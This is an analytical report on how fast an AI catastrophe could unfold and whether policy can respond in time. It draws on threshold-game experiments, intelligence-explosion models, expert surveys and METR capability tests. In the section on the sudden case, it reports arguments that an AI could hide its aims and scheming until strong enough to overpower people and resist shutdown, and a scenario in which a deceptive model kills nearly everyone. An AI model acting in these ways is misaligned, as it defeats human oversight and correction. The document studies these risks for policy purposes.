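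One response, which the report discusses, is to agree in advance on what to do if a test or an incident gives a particular result. This removes most of the decision time from the response, but it helps only if someone is watching for that result and those who made the commitment keep it when it becomes expensive. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence. They recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models and report incidents. These rules cost little if the danger turns out to be small, so they avoid most of the risk of wasted precaution. They shorten the time needed to confirm a harm, but do nothing to stop one that develops faster than the reports arrive.

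### Games with a known and an unknown threshold

A government that knows it should act early may still wait for others to pay. Researchers have studied this by giving groups of volunteers real money and telling them they will lose most of it unless the group spends enough on prevention.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) ran the first well-known version in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment, groups of six people started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left and the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it did not, they lost their remaining money with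 a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

A fair share was €20, which left a player with €20 for certain. A player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Gambling was therefore sensible at 10% risk and a bad mistake at 90%. Yet only about half the groups reached the target at 90% risk, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, a later theoretical study, notes that most groups missed by a small margin, which is the worst result because the players paid for prevention and suffered the disaster anyway.

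Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players do not. Players who knew the threshold almost always avoided the disaster, and uncertainty about how bad it would be made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

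In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes for cooperation to fail. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each player in a group of ten received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Before playing a single round, players made non-binding announcements of what they thought the group should do and what they would contribute themselves.

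The incentives explain much of the result. To reach 150 chips, the group had to buy all the cheap ones and 50 of the expensive ones, at an average cost of €6 a player. If the threshold is known to be 150, the person who buys the 150th chip saves €15. If it could be anywhere in a range of w chips, each chip bought within the range reduces the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. A selfish player gains from buying it only if the total is more than €1.

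| Threshold (number of chips) | Buyer's gain from one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups stopped succeeding between the second and third rows, where the private gain from a chip falls below its price. Even in the last row, the group as a whole would have been better off buying every chip, since that cost each player €11, returned €10 and removed the risk of losing €15. The 145 to 155 groups often failed even though players had an incentive to buy, probably because that incentive applies only once the group has bought about 145 chips. A player who doubts that the others will buy enough has no reason to start on the expensive chips.

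Known odds are themselves a simplification. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a review of such experiments, reports that knowing the probabilities of the possible thresholds, rather than nothing about them, helped groups in some studies and made no difference in others. An unknown threshold reduced cooperation in either case. Nobody can currently say to within 10% how capable or how widely used AI systems would have to be before people lost control of them, so the situation of negotiators on AI is closer to the last row of the table than to the second.

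In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg compared a "dangerous" loss, which had a threshold at an unknown point, with a "gradual" loss, which had no threshold. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, people cooperated more when they faced the uncertain threshold, but still not enough to be safe from it. In 1987, ozone loss looked gradual over most of the planet. On this evidence, that is the least promising case for cooperation, yet governments still agreed to act.

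### Warning in the middle of the game

Real negotiators may learn more about the threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at a university in Western Australia, in 40 groups of six. The rules followed Milinski's: each player got $40, and players lost 90% of their remaining money if the group paid too little. In one treatment the players knew that the threshold was $120. In the other three it could be anything from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, players in two of those three treatments received an unexpected message that narrowed the range, to $84–156 in one and $108–132 in the other.

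| Treatment | Average paid by the group | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | $119 | 90% |
| Threshold uncertain throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Warning, range narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Warning, range narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

Contributions jumped within a round of the precise warning, while the vague warning had little effect. The jump is encouraging for a ratchet, because it shows that a group can recover from a slow start if good evidence arrives halfway. But the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant, with ten groups in each treatment, and only 20% of the groups with the precise warning paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe. The rules also guaranteed that the warning came while there was still time to pay, so the experiment tests whether people use a warning but not how often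 they get one.

Intermediate targets seem to help a little. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski's group in which players had to reach a first target by the middle of the game. Contributions rose towards that deadline, fell sharply after it and then rose again, and the groups were slightly more likely to reach the final target. A treaty that sets a modest first limit may likewise lead countries to increase their efforts and then relax them.

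### From players to states

Milinski defends the comparison with climate conferences because he is convinced that the game correctly represents the basic interaction between the participants, though Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* describes the real situation as much more complex. The players in these games were mostly students or university staff, who stood to lose a few tens of euros or dollars in about an hour. States negotiate for years over billions and over lives, and they can sign binding treaties, restrict trade with those who stay out and pay poorer countries to take part. Most of these differences should make states better at cooperating than strangers in a laboratory.

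Other differences make cooperation harder for states. The players bore the loss at the end of the session, whereas a government pays for prevention now and the benefit may go to people who are not yet voters. The players also trusted the experimenter's account of the danger, while governments dispute whether there is a threshold. Even in the games, pledges fell short of what players thought the group should do, and payments fell short of the pledges whenever the threshold was uncertain.

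The games also resemble climate and ozone more than they resemble AI. In the games a group is safe if its total contribution is large enough, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. If a single developer could cause an AI catastrophe by training one dangerous system, restraint by all the others would not compensate. Groups would probably succeed even less often in a game where one defector was enough to make them fail.

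The percentages should therefore not be applied to states. The samples are also small. With ten groups per treatment, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%. The comparisons between treatments are more trustworthy, because the same kind of people played for the same money and only the information changed. Several teams have found that people cooperate much less when they do not know where the threshold is, and warnings have so far helped only when they were precise.

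Anna Dreber, then a researcher at Harvard and co-author of a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that had failed could do better if they played again. States can practise this way on reversible harms, but they get only one attempt to prevent an irreversible disaster.

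## Scenarios and expert judgement on how an AI catastrophe would unfold

Ozone scientists could calculate the warning time afterwards from a measured stock of gas and its known rate of decay. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. The evidence consists of scenarios and expert estimates, and the experts disagree on whether the harm would arrive within months, build up over decades or stay small enough to correct by ordinary means.

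### The sudden case

The best-known argument that an AI catastrophe would be sudden is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Combined with the older idea that AI could speed up its own development, the argument has five steps.

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Each generation of systems improves the next so quickly that years of progress take months.
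3. This produces a system able to overpower any human attempt to stop it.
4. The system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and did not detect in weaker systems.
5. People cannot shut it down or retrain it, so they get no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend step 4 by pointing to how companies build AI models. Nobody writes down a model's aims. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and many different aims could produce the same scores. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. For step 5 they use the example of a space probe. Engineers can test it thoroughly on the ground, but it only faces real conditions after launch, when they can no longer bring it back for repair.

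*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, puts dates on such a sequence. A fictional company automates its research until it makes about a year of progress every week. Its staff then find signs that the newest model is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to stop, with a Chinese rival only months behind. In one ending the committee carries on, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other it slows down and people keep control. In both endings the warning comes only months before the point of no return. The group later moved its forecasts to later dates and then to earlier ones again. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), its November 2026 update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

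Steps 1 and 2 determine how fast the sudden case unfolds. Without them, AI systems could still become powerful enough for step 3, but people would have more years to study the systems first. Steps 3 and 4 make the harm permanent, and step 5 follows from them almost by definition. If AI research cannot speed itself up, people would therefore have more warning, but the damage could still be irreparable.

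Step 4 is the most disputed. Critics argue that trouble would show early, because systems slightly too weak to overpower people would make clumsy attempts that developers could learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system that can tell it would lose has a reason to behave well until it could win, so good behaviour in weaker systems proves little. Their answer requires nearly perfect concealment. If AI develops in many small steps, some system will probably be able to scheme before it can hide its scheming. If AI develops in a few large jumps, that stage may last only weeks. The dispute over step 4 therefore depends partly on step 2, because the speed of progress determines how many chances people get to catch a failure.

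AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He is only one researcher, but he had spent years arguing that AI would advance gradually enough for people to make it safe.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the case for steps 1 and 2 in September. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They use *intelligence explosion* to mean years of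 AI progress compressed into months or less. They cite Anthropic's report that its AI systems did 26% of its internal research work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Their mechanism depends on copying AI systems that can do research. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and training another takes years, but a company can run as many copies of such a system as its computers allow. Dong Jing's *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article about the paper on the financial site Wallstreetcn, reports the paper's estimate that the computers a leading company already owns could do the work of at least several million top researchers.

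Whether this leads to an explosion depends on the *return to research*, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. After full automation, AI workers do the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

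A simple version of the model shows how sensitive the result is. Let g be the yearly growth rate of software efficiency at the moment of full automation. The time until progress is ten times as fast is then

0.9 ÷ (g × (1 − 1/r)) years.

Efficiency has been roughly tripling every year, which makes g about 1.1. Dong reports a range for r of 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data on three areas of AI research. The tenfold speed-up takes 4.9 years with r = 1.2 and 1.7 years with r = 1.9. Chan and colleagues estimate about a year and a half, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The simple formula leaves out the jump in effort when millions of AI workers first join, which would shorten these times, and bottlenecks, which would lengthen them.

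At their fastest, the parties to the Montreal Protocol took about a year and a half to turn a new finding into a binding limit. At that pace, regulators who started at the moment of full automation would have time for one decision, which would take effect when AI was already advancing ten times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop already sustains itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no people and no chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

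return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. The third quantity is about 6.5. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more index point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, so switching to it would have to raise the company's research productivity by at least about 15%.

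Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% for each point the best models improve. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that a recent model made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points the best models had gained since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, so the true figure is probably lower. They also think it is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

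The two papers differ on the return to research, and this difference matters more than you would expect from either result alone. The table combines the condition above with the simple formula.

| Return to research | Productivity gain per index point needed now | Time to tenfold speed after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% | never, as progress stays steady |
| 1.2 (low end in Chan and colleagues) | 13% | 4.9 years |
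| 1.5 | 10% | 2.5 years |
| 1.9 (high end in Chan and colleagues) | 8% | 1.7 years |

At the high end, the present 9% would already be enough. But the historical data behind that range may make the loop look stronger than it would be during an explosion, when the number of AI workers could grow much faster than the number of chips. In the years the data cover, the computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, millions of extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

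Another limit comes from work that AI cannot speed up. Suppose training a model takes two stages of 50 days each, and AI research makes the second almost instantaneous. Total time falls from 100 days to 50 and stays there until somebody improves the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which start quickly and then stall. Chan and colleagues accept that limits on hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could prevent an explosion, but they think the early evidence suggests that the loop could overcome the last two.

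People often overlook the time a company needs to train a model, use it for research and then train the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless this generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation took three months, there would be four a year. That would rule out the most extreme mathematical version of an explosion, but four large improvements in a year could still be more than regulators could follow.

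Researchers also disagree about what the growing use of AI in AI research means. According to the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### The slow case

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that most writers consider only one way a permanent catastrophe could happen, a single overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She calls this type *decisive*. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived. Her scenario combines manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. None of these would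 be a catastrophe alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a society whose citizens trust neither the news nor the government would recover more slowly from an attack on its power grid.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slow catastrophe that needs no sudden shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people. A government that lives on taxes from wages needs healthy and educated workers, and it has to worry about strikes. A government that drew nearly all its income from AI companies would need its citizens much less, as some oil-rich states already do. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a firm that kept people in jobs that AI did better would lose customers, and a country that slowed the change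 would fall behind its rivals. People could end up without influence over their future even if all the AI systems did exactly what their owners asked.

In this case the harm may take decades, as ozone depletion did, but two features that made the Montreal Protocol work could be missing, namely a measurement that everyone accepts and agreement that the change is bad. Total ozone over Halley Bay fell by a third, and everyone agreed that this was bad. There is no agreed way to measure a fall in the share of decisions that people make, and each step looks like an improvement to the people who take it, because the AI system is cheaper or better than the person it replaces. Even a good measurement can mislead if it tracks the wrong thing. In the simulated world without a treaty, ozone over the tropics changed little for forty years while the chemistry that would destroy it sped up. Kulveit and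 colleagues want researchers to track quantities closer to the cause, such as the share of income that goes to human workers.

The other missing feature is a response that stays intact while the harm grows, since disempowerment would weaken the voters, courts and officials who would have to reverse it. Suppose the point of no return is 20 years away and a society at full strength needs 8 years to respond. If its institutions stay strong, it can start as late as year 12. Now let them lose 5% of their original strength every year, so that a response begun in year t takes

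8 ÷ (1 − 0.05t) years.

The society then has to start by about year 7. These numbers are invented, but any harm that damages the means of repairing it makes the best time to act earlier, when the evidence is weaker. A slow harm can also become permanent without any dramatic event if the people who want to reverse it no longer have the votes, the money or the skills.

The slow case has weaknesses too. It rests on reasoning and on comparisons with oil states and earlier industrial change, and no one has yet measured disempowerment by AI. Citizens could vote to tax AI companies and share out the income while they still have the power to do so. AI could also strengthen ordinary people by giving them cheap legal, medical and political advice. Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that such corrections would be too weak or too late, and the history of industrialisation gives examples on both sides.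 Workers in nineteenth-century Britain lost much of their bargaining power to machines, but later won the vote and trade unions.

### The case for ordinary correction

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects both pictures. It separates inventing new AI methods from building useful products and from the spread of these products through the economy. The last stage is slow because people have to change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electricity, since they first had to redesign their buildings around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. The paper also cites evidence that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours.

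If AI spreads slowly, there is time for feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a widely used program meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. Independent researchers discovered this, and hospitals could respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous aims in AI systems to be discovered in the same way. A company would give a system power over something important only after it had proved reliable in less important work, so a badly flawed system would fail long before it could do much damage. For this reason, they advise building up society's ability to absorb shocks.

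This works well against the slow case and against much misuse. It works less well against the sudden case, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the strongest systems for internal use. The wider economy would then provide no feedback on the systems that matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a system confined to a laboratory has little power over the outside world. Its power would depend on its internet access and on what its operators let it do.

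Cunningham and colleagues partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. They distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI research, from *broad* ones, which raise output across the economy, and they think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and more slowly at messy work, so an explosion might leave most jobs as they were. But a computer can also check whether an attempt to break into a computer system has worked, so a narrow acceleration could still be dangerous.

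Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, objects to strict rules on different grounds. He believes that today's language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence and that researchers still need to invent the methods that would. In 2024 he compared calls to control superintelligent AI to demanding safe transatlantic jets in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Engineers made jets safe by building them, studying their failures and improving the designs, and he expects the same for AI. He also warns that early rules would favour a few large companies over open research.

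One reply to LeCun is that aircraft are a favourable example, because each early crash killed dozens of people and investigators could study the wreck afterwards. His analogy holds if AI failures stay that small, which is disputed. If, as he forecasts, nobody can build superintelligence for decades, a law banning only superintelligence would stop very little. The harm would come from a law so broad that it also blocked useful work.

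Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, gives a second reply in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion. He argues that governments can police the development of superintelligence now because it needs huge data centres and almost all the most advanced chips come from one company in Taiwan. As algorithms and chips improve, the necessary equipment could shrink until nobody could monitor it, so he urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, he claims that the critical period is now. His case depends heavily on when monitoring would fail, but he offers no date or measured trend for this. If it would fail in two years, waiting for better evidence gives up the chance of control, whereas if it would take twenty, governments could learn a good deal first.

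### Speed, warning and repair by type of harm

Some events called "AI catastrophe" resemble ozone depletion much more than others. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause, into misuse by people, systems with the wrong aims, and effects of AI on society as a whole. Sorting them by timescale and reversibility is more useful to a regulator who must choose between acting now and waiting to learn more. The entries below are judgements based on past epidemics, cyberattacks and dictatorships, and on the arguments above.

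| Harm | Speed once it starts | Warning beforehand | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI | Weeks to months | Little, if the attacker works in secret | Society recovers, but the dead do not |
| Cyberattack on power, banks or hospitals | Minutes to days | Many smaller attacks | Usually possible within days or months |
| Loss of control over a powerful AI system | Days to years, disputed | Tests and small incidents, unless the system hides its aims | Probably none |
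| Concentration of power in a company or state | Months to decades | Visible, but its supporters deny it | Slow, and perhaps impossible if AI replaces soldiers and police |
| Erosion of institutions | Years to decades | Plentiful but hard to interpret | Slow, and harder the longer it goes on |

Gradual rules suit cyberattacks best. Companies and governments see small attacks all the time, can usually restore the damaged systems, and learn from each attack. This gives them better feedback than the ozone layer gave before 1985. But a single attack that cut power to a continent for months could kill a great many people, so gradual rules suit only ordinary attacks.

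A pandemic differs from ozone depletion mainly in speed. Grey and Segerie class the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as catastrophes from which humanity eventually recovered, and humanity would probably recover from most engineered diseases too. But an engineered disease would spread across the world before any government could write a new rule about AI, so limits on what models will explain about pathogens, and stocks of vaccines and protective equipment, would have to be in place before the outbreak.

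Concentration of power is harder to classify. Dictatorships have usually fallen in the end, often because soldiers refused to fire on crowds or officials stopped cooperating. A ruler with obedient AI systems would depend much less on soldiers and officials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that rapid progress could force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including decisions about new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. The harms listed as slow in the table could then happen quickly. Chan and colleagues make the related point that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead over rivals into a decisive one.

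The harms also affect one another. A healthy society can repair the damage from a cyberattack, but one that has already lost the necessary trust or engineers may not be able to. For this reason, Kasirzadeh argues for treating the accumulative type as a catastrophe in its own right. A regulator can therefore allow more trial and error with cyberattacks only while the institutions that repair the damage remain sound.

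*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 types of risk. Using the *Delphi method*, the experts rated each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their ratings. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 21.6% the loss of a shared sense of reality. With affordable precautions, all the estimates were lower, but five stayed above 10%, including those for weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

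The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina passed the second threshold in 2005, and the United States recovered. The percentages therefore reflect how worried the panel was about very large harms in the next few years, but they are weak evidence about irreversible ones.

### What researchers expect

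AI Impacts, a research group in California, runs the largest repeated survey of AI researchers. It conducted the fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The survey went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

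One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a few very high answers pulled the mean up to 18.3%. The wording covers both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of influence, so it is unclear which of the two the researchers had in mind.

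Earlier editions asked more directly about speed. They defined *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked what would happen after that.

| Question | Edition | Median answer or share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people at all tasks within 2 years of that point | 2016 | 10% |
| Chance that it is vastly better at all professions within 30 years | 2022 | 60% |
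| Chance that world technology improves explosively within 2 years | 2016 | 20% |
| Chance that it improves about ten times as fast within 30 years | 2022 | 80% |
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | 2022 | "about even chance" |

Katja Grace and colleagues published the 2016 answers, and the 2022 answers come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The typical respondent expected enormous change over the decades after human-level AI and gave a sudden jump a modest probability. A one-in-five chance of explosive change within two years is a one-in-five chance that a response that followed the Montreal Protocol's timetable would begin too late.

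The Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% of respondents to the 2023 edition of a survey of researchers thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The question described a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The 2022 results suggest that the Institute overstates the result, because the survey's "about even" category starts just above 40%. A more careful reading is that about half of the researchers gave the argument at least a 40% chance of being right.

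The answers can change a great deal with the wording of the question. In the latest edition, the median year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance was 2042, down from 2061 in the first edition. For the automation of every occupation, the same researchers' answer was 2098. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 56-year gap is larger than any change between editions.

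A pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions, how likely it was that effective computing power would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective computing power is the combined effect of more chips and better software. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was answering a different question, and he has more information and a larger stake in the answer than the study's participants.

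Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the questions. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but their employers gain when investors believe that AI is about to become far more powerful. Portfolio reports that company researchers are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because their employers now publish less. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 26% said that AI capable of improving itself already existed and 35% said it would take between 3 and 25 years. The poll is small, but answers this far apart suggest that the researchers understood the term differently.

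Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the answers of several hundred AI models to AI Impacts' question, asked word for word. The 10% in the title matches the median answer from human researchers. But companies train such models on text from the internet, which includes articles about the earlier surveys, so the match does not confirm the estimate. Researchers can also agree because they have read one another's work.

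Forecasters learn to be accurate by comparing predictions with results. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days can count how often it rained. Nobody can do this with a single event that has never happened, and a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated for months. By the end, the median expert gave about a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. Neither group persuaded the other, and no outcome before 2100 could fully settle which was right.

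Experts can also all overlook the same thing, as the US National Academy's committees did on ozone, even though they had far better data than anyone has on AI catastrophes. Researchers who imagine AI risk mainly as a takeover, or mainly as misuse, could make a similar mistake in either direction.

Surveys are more reliable as evidence that experts disagree. These figures contradict both the claim that nearly all experts expect a catastrophe and the claim that only a fringe does. Researchers also disagree about policy. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% said faster development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% preferred slower development and 29% the current pace. Foreign-policy specialists agree more about governments than about the technology. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 of them in 2026, almost all thought that governments were failing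 to keep pace with AI.

A government can act even when experts disagree about the probability. By the test applied earlier to the town's treatment plant, a precaution against a harm with a 10% probability is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent is more than 10 times its cost. At the superforecasters' 0.4%, the loss must be more than 250 times the cost. Requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would pass the test at either probability for a loss the size of a pandemic, provided that the reports gave a realistic chance of preventing it. A permanent ban on advanced AI would cost far more, so whether it was justified could depend on which probability the government used.

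## Tests of AI models as a source of warning

Unlike surveys of what researchers expect, tests show what an AI model does when given a task. They are therefore the nearest thing AI has to the instruments at Halley Bay, and a developer can even run them before anyone outside the company uses the model. But they measure what a model can do, not how much harm it will cause, and the best-known test no longer has enough hard tasks for the strongest models.

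### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that studies what AI systems can do without human help, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

The current version uses 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the model six times, along with tools such as a computer on which to run programs. Finally it fits a curve that relates the model's chance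 of success, p, to the time t that a person needs. In simplified form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

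A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks on which a model's results can differ widely. METR looked at tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, which is close to the horizon it first estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and the assessment cycle

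METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimate with more tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

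The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel reports about every four years. Over four years, a quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(48/d). CFC concentrations grew by a few percent a year in the 1980s, and the table uses 4% a year. The table also includes AISI's estimates for cybersecurity tasks.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| CFC concentrations at 4% a year | about 18 years | 1.17-fold |
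| AISI's cyber horizon, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 64-fold |
| METR's 50% horizon, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 116-fold |
| AISI's cyber horizon, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 1,200-fold |
| METR's 80% horizon since late 2024 | 4 months | about 4,100-fold |
| METR's 50% horizon since 2024 | 89 days | nearly 90,000-fold |

Ozone scientists could publish a report and expect the atmosphere to look much the same when governments read it. For the AI horizon to grow no more than 17% between reports, an AI panel would have to report every seven weeks if the horizon doubles every seven months, and every four weeks if it doubles every four months. The 2026 ozone assessment allowed seven months between its deadline for new papers and delivery of the full report. In that time, the AI horizon would double once at the slower pace and nearly twice at the faster one.

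The large multiples are arithmetic and should not be read as forecasts. From a horizon of 16 hours, a 116-fold rise would lead to tasks that take a person about 11 months of full-time work, and a 4,100-fold rise to tasks that take 33 years. Nobody has a set of 33-year tasks to test a model on, and it is unclear what such a task would be.

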